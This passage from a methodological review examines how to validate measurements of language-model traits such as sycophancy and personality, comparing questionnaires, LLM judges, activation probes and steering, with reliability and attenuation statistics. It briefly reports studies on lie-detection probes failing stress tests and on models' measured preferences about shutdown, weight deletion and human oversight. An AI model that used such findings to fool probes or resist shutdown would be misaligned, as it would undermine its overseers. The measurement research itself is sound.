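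For convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues looked for same-trait correlations of at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, they compared each of these with the eight correlations between different traits in its row and column, ignoring minus signs, and required an average gap of at least 0.40. The instruct models gave these averages, listed from the widest gap to the narrowest:

| Model | Gap | Same trait | Different traits |
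|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
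| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Seven models pass the gap rule, but two of these passes are doubtful because the paper's summary lists gaps of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails despite a same-trait correlation of 0.84, because its scores on different traits also correlate strongly. All six base models fail, with same-trait correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

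The base models' failure may be due more to the cases than to the questionnaires. For the base model PaLM 62B, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the BFI scores were identical within each trait, so at least half of the 1,250 copies had the same score on each trait. The biographies had created hardly any differences between the copies, which left little variation for testing whether the two questionnaires agreed.

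The gap rule is also looser than Campbell and Fiske's criteria in some ways. Because it uses averages, it can hide failures on individual traits. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct reached 0.40, but the paper reports that only two of its five same-trait correlations were the highest in their row and column. The rule also leaves out correlations between different traits on the same questionnaire, which criterion 3 requires.

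### Whether the personas create the agreement

The same biography comes before both questionnaires, and some biographies nearly state the answer, with sentences such as "I'm usually very shy" or "I'm a happy person." Any model that understands the first sentence and follows instructions should score low on extraversion both times. The correlation would then show that both questionnaires measure shyness and that the model can stay in character, but not that the model has any level of extraversion of its own. The gap rule does little to rule this out, because a sentence about shyness raises the agreement between the two extraversion scores much more than it links extraversion to, say, openness.

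Other studies suggest that simulated people can be too consistent. The two reflection tests in *Imperfectly Imperfect* correlate 0.36 in people, but 0.88 to 0.97 in the three sets of persona-prompted copies whose scores varied. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models predicted people's scores on various psychological scales from their Big Five results, and the correlations among the predicted scores were about 1.4 times as strong as those among people's actual scores. But of 16 pairs of measures that *Imperfectly Imperfect* could compare with human data, Claude Sonnet 5 preserved the human correlation in 11 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13.

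The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250 cases, because each biography appears 25 times with small changes of wording, and two biographies of a widowed photographer are nearly identical. If the biographies produce most of the differences between cases, the effective sample size is closer to 50. For a correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval would then run from 0.39 to 0.75, instead of from 0.56 to 0.63. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves decided that the duplicated personas did not vary randomly enough for a conventional factor analysis.

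They argue that the design is necessary because a single score per model gives no correlation. Random resampling gives none either, because nothing links a particular run of one questionnaire to a particular run of the other. Reproducible personas provide that link, and changing the wording tests whether the results hold under different instructions. Their other evidence is that the base models received the same biographies before the same questionnaires, but their scores did not agree. A shared prompt is therefore not enough, because the model also has to apply it consistently.

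To check that one questionnaire was not merely validating another, they also had four models write social media posts from 2,250 persona prompts and used separate software to estimate personality from the posts. These estimates correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Comparing posts with a questionnaire varies the method much more than comparing two questionnaires, but the prompts were also more explicit. Each now added trait adjectives such as "energetic" and "talkative" to the biography, at one of nine strengths from extremely low to extremely high. The shared prompt is therefore even more likely to be a source of the agreement here, and the extreme levels may have widened the spread of scores, which also raises correlations.

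Because of this objection, the results can't be read as evidence of a model's own personality. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim in the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". Serapio-García doesn't treat questionnaire answers as sufficient either. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, he warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks when given the same prompts.

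Researchers could test the objection on the existing data by separating the two levels again, with biographies in place of models. If the biographies create the agreement, scores will correlate strongly across the averages for the 50 biographies and weakly across the 25 variants of each biography. A weak correlation across the variants would not be conclusive, because changing "Thinking about the statement" to "Reflecting on the statement" probably creates very little spread in the scores.

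*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) replaces the written description with a set of continuous numbers fitted to people's personality scores, and trains a model to respond to them. This removes the problem of wording, but the same numbers would still precede both questionnaires, so any agreement between the two would still show how consistently the model responds to an input the researcher chose.

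## Turning behavior, self-report, probes and steering into comparable scores

Computing a correlation requires one number per case from each method, but none of the four methods gives one directly. A behavioral test produces text, a questionnaire produces probabilities over answer options, a probe produces a reading at every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word), and steering produces a change in the model's output. How researchers convert these into single numbers can affect which measures seem to agree.

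### Scoring behavior

A behavioral score is often the average grade over many scenarios, and the grader is often another language model, called a judge. Researchers check a judge by correlating its grades with people's, but the result depends on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. A sycophancy judge's agreement with people could also depend on who the raters are, because people who enjoy flattery may not grade it the way researchers do.

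Judges also differ in how harshly they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of more than 100,000 essay gradings, all the judges had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56) despite large differences in severity. These differences matter when different judges grade different cases, because a single judge's severity shifts all the scores together. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* barred judges from grading models by their own developer, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded Google's models but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. This prevents favoritism, but if Gemini is the harshest judge, Google's models will score higher than the rest for that reason alone. A researcher can estimate each judge's severity from replies that all of them graded, and subtract it.

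*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed most closely with people on a 0–5 grading scale and least closely on a 0–10 scale.

Some scores can be computed without a judge. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents a scenario and measures the probability the model assigns to each of five prewritten replies, though the model might never write any of them. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, counted an agent's actions. An agent scored 1 for autonomy if it never asked the user for help, and 1 for deference if it asked at least once. The autonomy and deference scores are objective, but they correlate at −1 by definition.

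### Scoring self-reports

For a rating question, the researcher can record a sampled answer, the most probable answer, or the expected rating, which weights each option k by its probability p:

expected rating = Σ k · p(k)

Suppose two models both answer 7 on a 0–9 scale. Both assign 7 a probability of 0.6, but the first assigns the remaining 0.4 to 6 and the second assigns it to 9. Their expected ratings are 6.6 and 7.8, a difference that the written answers don't show.

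Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared the most probable digit, a sampled digit and the expected rating on 32,000 answers from eight models about states such as happiness and interest. The most probable digit was nearly always one of a few values, while the expected rating varied about as much as sampled answers. For happiness, the expected rating had a rank correlation of 0.44 with a happiness probe, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for the sampled one. For impulsivity, all three correlations were about 0.1. The study read the probe after asking the question, which itself shifts the reading.

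One option can correspond to several tokens, for instance with and without a leading space, and the researcher has to add their probabilities. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option with two variants at 0.25 each. Its total of 0.50 is higher than that of an option with a single variant at 0.40, but a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second option. The same paper sums the probabilities of all valid options to check that the model is answering in the required format. Some companies make these sums hard to calculate by limiting which tokens they return. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens.

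The choice between written and expected ratings often makes little difference. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the two correlated between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the model and question.

### Scoring probes

Researchers usually read a probe at the layer where it best separates held-out texts. Martorell and Bianchi chose layers this way, using 40 texts that expressed one extreme or the other of each state. Choosing the layer that correlates best with the behavioral score would build in the agreement the study is supposed to test.

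*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to take the reading: from the last token, from an average over the reply, or from a weighted average with learned weights. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects made-up statements, averaging over the reply worked better than reading any single token in all 28 combinations of layer and model. But for preferences, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that single tokens near the end of the prompt worked better than an average over the task description in the one model where it compared them. Position can also change what the score means. An average over the reply may pick up flattering words that the judge also grades, whereas a reading at the end of the prompt comes before the model writes anything.

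Raw readings are not comparable across models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), the typical activation vector had a length of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. If models are the cases, the researcher can run the same reference texts through each one and rescale its readings so that unflattering texts average 0 and flattering texts average 1. Martorell and Bianchi standardized readings within each model, which suits comparisons between conversations but would give every model the same average.

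### Steering strength and side effects

The multiplier α sets the strength of steering, and a large α damages the output. Yap steered a Qwen agent toward autonomy. At α = 2, its requests for help fell from about one per scenario to 0.12, and its other actions rose from 0.3 to 2.1. At α = 5, it took no actions at all, yet it would get a perfect autonomy score, because the score depends only on whether the agent asked for help. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that when α is very large, a model's output stops depending on the prompt.

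Researchers therefore limit the side effects. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, raised the dose until fluency fell, for example, below 95% of its unsteered average. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at the dose where each scores 80 for coherence. Such limits are necessary because steering can make text much less coherent than prompting does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same traits.

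### Fitting steering into the matrix

A steering effect measures how much an intervention changes a model's sycophancy, so it can't serve as a score for how sycophantic the model already is. A model that flatters at every opportunity might show almost no effect when steered toward sycophancy, because its sycophancy score has no room to rise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "natural" when it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points.

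Steering results can go in a separate steering-response matrix, where each row is a direction, each column is a measured score, and each cell shows how much steering along that direction changed that score. In this invented example, the effects are in standard deviations and both directions have the same side effects.

| | Sycophancy score | Caution score | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy direction | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
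| Caution direction | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Column mean | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The caution direction appears to have failed, since it moves sycophancy more than caution. But the sycophancy score may simply be easier to move, whatever the direction. To separate these explanations, the researcher removes the row and column means:

trait-specific effect = cell − row mean − column mean + overall mean

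For the sycophancy direction and the sycophancy score, this is 1.0 − 0.70 − 0.85 + 0.65 = 0.10. For the caution direction and the caution score, it is 0.5 − 0.60 − 0.45 + 0.65 = 0.10. The other two cells are each −0.10. Each direction therefore affects its own trait a little more than the direction's overall strength and the score's sensitivity would predict. This trait-specific effect is small compared with the average effect of 0.65, which might come from something general such as a change in tone.

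In a two-by-two table, the four results always have the same magnitude, so they cannot show that one direction is specific and the other is not; that requires more traits. Subtraction also assumes that strength and sensitivity combine by addition. If they multiply instead, the expected value of a cell is its row mean times its column mean, divided by the overall mean. This gives 0.92 for the first cell and 0.42 for the last, still below the observed 1.0 and 0.5.

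Simpler summaries can mislead. Yap divides a direction's effect on its own trait by its largest effect on any other trait, which would give the caution direction a failing score of 0.71. None of Yap's five directions scored above 1, but the autonomy and deference directions never could, because any change in one of those traits' scores produces an equal and opposite change in the other. Blas and colleagues correlate the target trait's score with the score of every other trait across doses, then average the absolute values. Correlation ignores the size of a change, so a trait that rises by a hundredth of a point at each dose counts as much as one that rises sharply.

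Another solution is to give each model a susceptibility slope and add it to the ordinary matrix as a column. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) steers at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a line to the average behavior. If a model flatters in 20, 30 and 40% of replies at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, its slope is 10 percentage points per unit. The slope measures how easily steering changes flattery rather than how often the model flatters, so we have no strong reason to expect it to correlate with the other sycophancy scores. Some replies can also move the wrong way even when the average moves the right way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of such replies separately. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, adds that a larger effect at a single dose could mean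 either that a smaller dose is needed or that the maximum effect is larger.

Researchers can also create the cases by steering one model at several doses and scoring each steered copy by behavioral test, self-report and probe. This guarantees that the cases differ but, as with checkpoints, measures that merely drift together will correlate. Blas and colleagues found that 56% of the trends in traits they were not steering had a correlation with dose of about 0.87 or stronger, positive or negative. Crossing five doses of a sycophancy direction with five doses of a caution direction gives 25 cases in which the two doses vary independently.

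Adding αw to the activations automatically raises the probe reading h · w by α(w · w). With the earlier direction w = (2, 0), a dose of α = 0.5 adds 2. To avoid this, the researcher can run the unsteered model on the steered replies and take the probe reading from that run.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Researchers often use one direction both to read a concept and to steer toward it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same direction is best for both purposes, using three instruct models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment.

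They compared a continuous family of directions. At one end is the mean difference, the recipe for w given earlier. Toward the other end is the Fisher discriminant, which also takes account of how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the group averages differ by 2 on one activation and by 1 on another, and the variances within groups are 4 and 0.25. The mean difference is (2, 1). If the activations vary independently, the Fisher discriminant divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.5, 4). It relies mostly on the second activation, where the groups overlap less. The family between them is

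w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within groups and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference and a small one approaches the Fisher discriminant. In the example, setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, gives about (0.33, 0.42). (The real models have more activations than there were example texts, so the small-λ end was not exactly the Fisher discriminant.)

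To measure side effects, they compared the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences with and without steering, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the predictions are the same. They then compared all directions at the same small value of this divergence, so no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

The best probes had λ near the average variance within groups. They scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. One reason is that it was only weakly aligned with the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 across the models'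 tests, and the limit on side effects allowed only slightly stronger steering.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. They counted all directions within one standard error of the top score as best, and the sets of best steering directions and best probes overlapped in four of the 59 cases. This result also held when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

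They also transferred directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, it kept a smaller share than the probe did. This is only a tendency, because the 12 comparisons involve the same three models, nine of them were inconclusive by criteria set in advance, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

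A probe that predicts sycophancy well but steers poorly may still measure sycophancy. Yap found that probes for risk and tool use predicted their labels equally well, but steering produced new behavior only with the tool-use direction, and concluded that the risk direction was "causally inert". That may be true, but Yap did not try steering with the difference in mean activations, which might have worked better.

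In a multitrait-multimethod study, researchers should choose the probe and steering directions separately and fix both before comparing the results. Even then, the two methods are only weakly independent if both directions come from the same labeled texts. For example, if the texts labeled as flattering were also longer, both directions could encode length.

### Probes that read a correlated concept

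Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls an unwanted attribute that affects a probe's score a nuisance and shows why accuracy cannot reveal it. Suppose T is 1 for flattering replies and 0 for others, and N is 1 for long replies and 0 for short ones. One probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.8N. The second probe gives unflattering replies 0 or 0.8 and flattering ones 1 or 1.8. Both probes score every flattering reply above every unflattering one, so both can separate the two groups with perfect accuracy, even though the second also gives long replies higher scores than short ones.

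Klein tests a probe by editing a text so that only the nuisance changes, then dividing the change in the probe score by the average score gap between texts with and without the target concept. A result of 0 means no net sensitivity to the nuisance, and 1 means the edit moves the score as much as changing the concept would. Placebo edits, which swap neutral words for synonyms, provide a comparison.

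In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect opinions of service in restaurant reviews. The nuisance variable was the reviewer's opinion of the food, which matched the opinion of service in 90% of the training reviews. Among probes on a Qwen model that were statistically as accurate as the best, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the full gap. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 across Klein's experiments. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed much of the net effect, but some probes still had a sensitivity of up to 0.28.

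A probe can learn a link that exists only in its training data. Words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, but probes trained on a sample that linked them to sentiment became sensitive to them. Klein therefore recommends naming plausible nuisances and testing each one. It also helps to choose the probe that works best on examples where the target and nuisance disagree, such as short flattering replies and long unflattering ones. In the three settings where the usual choice of probe was sensitive to the nuisance, this generally reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

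A lie-detection probe can respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than to truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples where the two conflict. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The other two tests set truth against the more probable answer and against the belief of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

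Klein's test complements the matrix. Two traits can really be correlated, so a correlation between a sycophancy probe and a warmth score does not prove that the probe is faulty. But if making a reply warmer without making it more flattering raises the probe's reading, the probe is at least partly measuring warmth. The edits must change only what they are meant to change. Klein used two language models to check this, and together they accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits. Passing the test also does not rule out the influence of nuisance variables that nobody identified.

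## Measuring reliability and correcting weak correlations

Two good measures of the same trait can still correlate weakly if their scores contain a lot of random error. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus error, where the true score is the average a case would get over endless repeats of the measurement:

x = Tx + ex and y = Ty + ey

The reliability of x is Rx = var(Tx)/var(x), and likewise for y. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y, but they enlarge both variances. The correlation therefore shrinks:

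r(observed) = cov(Tx, Ty) / √[var(x) · var(y)] = r(true) · √(Rx · Ry)

The shrinkage is called attenuation. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives the formula and credits it to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904.

Suppose a sycophancy questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, a behavioral test has a reliability of 0.40, and their true scores correlate 0.60. The observed correlation will be about 0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.36. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.60. With 25 models, the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about −0.04 to 0.66, so a researcher could not rule out that the two measures are unrelated.

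Adding models would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered around 0.36 rather than 0.60. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) make the same point about reaction-time tasks for people in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*. In their simulated example with 200 people and a typical number of trials, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. Only more trials per person would have reduced that bias.

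In the invented matrix, shortening the behavioral test cuts its reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. According to the formula, this multiplies its correlations with other measures by √(0.50/0.80), or about 0.79.

### What counts as a repeat

To estimate reliability, a researcher has to measure the same cases again and see how far the scores agree. What to change the second time depends on the method:

| Method | Useful repeats |
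|---|---|
| Behavioral test | Fresh replies, new scenarios, a second judge |
| Self-report | Resampled answers, reworded items, new items on the same trait |
| Probe | The same kind of probe fitted to new labeled texts |
| Steering | A direction computed from new pairs of texts |

Resampling is the least demanding of these. It is necessary even when the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice) is set to 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that rounding differences in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change the answers.

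Single answers can be noisy. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two sets of answers correlated 0.55. For another 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, each model's average over all 35 correlated 0.92 with its average on the second occasion. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If one measurement has reliability R, the average of K comparable ones has

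R(K) = K·R / [1 + (K − 1)·R]

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a behavioral test with a reliability of 0.40 would need six times as many scenarios to reach 0.80. This would raise the observed correlation in the example from 0.36 to 0.51.

Reliability also depends on how much the true scores vary across cases. If the error variance is 1, a test has a reliability of 0.80 among models whose true scores have a variance of 4, but only 0.50 among models whose true scores have a variance of 1. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability on the same cases they use for the matrix, rather than borrow an estimate from another study.

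Researchers often report a questionnaire's internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items rise and fall together across cases. Lin warns that response bias alone can produce a high alpha. Comparing results across different forms of a questionnaire is a stricter check. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models three forms of a questionnaire with two scales. One scale covers distress and other experiences that developers train assistants to disclaim, and the other covers warmth and a sense of meaning. The first form used the original items, the second used paraphrases of them, and the third used new items written from the trait definitions.

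Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Scores on the original items correlated 0.93 with scores from eight months earlier, and scores on the same scale correlated 0.84 across the three forms. The two scales correlated only 0.27 with each other, so a general tendency to give high or low answers cannot fully explain the agreement across forms. Most of what the scales measured therefore did not depend on the exact wording of the items.

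For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated how much more the models differed when answering as themselves than when simulating a person. This statistic did not replicate well. The new values correlated 0.54 with the original ones when the text was identical, 0.39 when it was a paraphrase and 0.11 when it was a new item. The same data can therefore support a conclusion about a model's score on a scale but not about a particular item.

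Consistency also depends on how a test is reworded. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), most models were acceptably consistent across alternate forms of tests of sexism, racism and morality, but not when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options.

Behavioral tests need a second judge because one judge can be consistently wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the cheaper judges had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single grading at temperature 0, but each judge tended to err in its own direction. Grading repeatedly with the same judge makes the average score more precise but doesn't remove that judge's bias.

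In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. If the same judge grades every case, how harshly it grades overall doesn't affect correlations, but its disagreements with other judges about particular responses still do.

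### How stable probes and steering directions are

Refitting a probe on new texts gives a somewhat different direction. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) refitted probes for moral concepts on 200 random resamples of the training data. The average cosine with the original direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers and above 0.80 in middle and late ones.

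To estimate reliability for the matrix, researchers should score the same cases with two probes and correlate the scores. The cosine between the probes' directions is not a substitute, because it ignores how much the activations vary across cases. For example, two probes with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose the two activations vary independently. If the second activation hardly varies, the probes rank the cases almost identically. If its standard deviation is three times that of the first, the probes' scores correlate only about 0.41.

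Steering directions become more stable with more training examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this with 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each set had 500 pairs of examples, one showing the behavior and one not. The paper compared directions computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs with the direction computed from all 500. For most sets, the average cosine similarity between them exceeded 0.90 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, though some sets converged more slowly.

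These figures overstate how stable the directions are, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the pairs vary independently around a fixed direction, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine of only about 0.86 between directions computed from two separate sets of 150. Testing new pairs in the same format would also miss variation between formats. The same study compared seven prompt formats, which gave distinctly different directions for the same behavior, although these steered about equally well.

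*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyzes directions computed as the average activation for texts that show a concept minus the average activation for random texts. With the concept texts held fixed, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random texts. Adding thousands of random texts would therefore remove most of the noise they contribute, but not the error from having only a few examples of a concept such as flattery.

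### Why repeating one prompt overstates reliability

If a researcher asks a model the same question five times, any quirk of its wording affects all five answers, so they may agree closely even though a different wording would have given a different result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B on questions about common misconceptions. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to two equivalent wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Rewording a question changed correctness more than repeating it did in 11 of the 12 settings tested.

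Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, separates sources of error such as the choice of judge and the choice of wording. The researcher crosses these conditions, using every judge with every wording, and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each condition and each combination of conditions. These amounts are called variance components.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 written requests to a professor for more time, using four wordings of the same grading instructions and grading five times with each wording. The components that affect how the requests rank are:

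| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests that hold across judges and wordings | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
| Judges rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Combinations of judge and wording rank them differently | 0.072 |
| Repeated gradings differ | 0.108 |

The components sum to 1.475, of which 1.089 would carry over to another judge and wording. The generalizability coefficient for a single grading is therefore 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. If the researcher only repeats the grading with the same judge and wording, the three middle components stay the same every time and look like real differences between requests. The apparent reliability is then (1.475 − 0.108)/1.475 = 0.93.

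Averaging five repeats would raise the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four gradings, from two judges using two wordings each, would raise it to 0.88. Lowering the temperature affects only the last component. A researcher who cares only about these three judges can count their disagreements as part of what the score measures, but the result then applies only to those judges.

A high reliability coefficient does not show that the scores are valid. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into all the simulated judges, and none of the reliability figures revealed it. One questionnaire for language models had reliabilities above 0.93 but did not predict the models' behavior.

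### How much of a measured preference belongs to the model

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied generalizability theory to questions about what language models prefer. The study covered 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, repetitive work and human oversight. It tested eight models on each outcome with five instruments, five times each.

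In one instrument, the model had to choose between two outcomes, and in another it had to predict such a choice. Two others offered points with a stated penalty, described in numbers in one and in words in the other, and recorded when the model stopped collecting points. In the fifth, the model had to give the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

Three models, including Anthropic's Claude, had too many missing scores for the main analysis. For the other five, the variance in scores divided as follows:

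| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes differ in the same way for all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Instruments rank the outcomes differently, whatever the model | 29.7% |
| Models rank the outcomes differently, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Models' differences depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Repeats differ | 31.1% |

The third and fourth rows cover how the models' preferences differ from one another. Of the variance in these two rows, 87.6% depended on the instrument and 12.4% did not. Some variance would depend on the instrument by chance even if all five instruments measured the same preferences. Hung simulated 200 studies in which they did, and the share that depended on the instrument averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

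The coefficient for a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes comes from the variance components behind the last three rows. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument component by 5, and averaging over all 25 answers divides the repeat component by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) ≈ 0.35

Reliability is 0.05 with one instrument used once and 0.35 with five instruments and five repeats of each. Increasing the repeats to ten would raise it only to 0.38, but increasing the instruments to ten would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, assuming that the new ones disagreed about as much as the original five.

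The average doesn't show how much the coefficient varied between outcomes. Human oversight had a coefficient of 0.89, so differences between models in their attitude toward it were largely consistent across instruments. For weight deletion, memory across conversations, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, the coefficient was 0. The five instruments together could not detect stable differences between the five models on these outcomes, but this doesn't mean that the models are indifferent to them.

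The study supports caution about any preference found with a single instrument, but it covers only five models. All five instruments rely on answers to text prompts; Hung planned a behavioral task but did not build it. The analysis also standardized each model's scores within each instrument, so it cannot show whether some models accept all the outcomes more readily than others do.

In a multitrait-multimethod study, the instruments would be the methods. The researcher should not use Hung's 0.35 or 0.05 to correct a correlation between two methods, because both figures count disagreement between methods as error. The matrix is supposed to reveal this disagreement, and the correction would hide it. The researcher should instead use the reliability within each method, measured over repeats such as new scenarios or wordings.

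Some conditions, such as the choice of judge, could count either as error or as part of the method. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose deciding this before the analysis. If the reported result specifies a condition, as in "accuracy with two examples in the prompt", the researcher analyzes each version of that condition separately. Otherwise, if any version would do equally well, the researcher averages over the versions and counts the differences between them as error.

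### When correction misleads

To correct for attenuation, a researcher divides the observed correlation by √(Rx · Ry). In the first example, 0.36/0.60 recovers the true correlation of 0.60. But this requires knowing the reliabilities, which in practice are estimates. If the researcher estimated the behavioral test's reliability as 0.10 instead of 0.40, the corrected correlation would be 1.20, which is impossible. An estimate of 0.90 would give a corrected correlation of only 0.40. Researchers are likely to overestimate reliability in this way when they measure it by repeating one prompt.

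Corrected correlations often fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1 when reliabilities are low. Rouder and colleagues simulated tasks with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1. Li and Ni found a more extreme case with two scores for how hard images are for a classifier to learn. They averaged each score over two training runs and correlated the two scores within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, and its absolute value was about 24,000 in one of them.

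Estimating the reliabilities from separate runs does not solve this, because an estimate can still be just above zero. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, this makes the average squared error of the corrected correlation infinite. Some researchers replace corrected values above 1 with 1 and those below −1 with −1, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does for correlations among human questionnaire scores. This keeps the values within the possible range but may not make them more accurate. In Li and Ni's simulation with 50 cases and reliabilities of 0.20, the average squared error was 0.52 with this fix and 0.12 with no correction.

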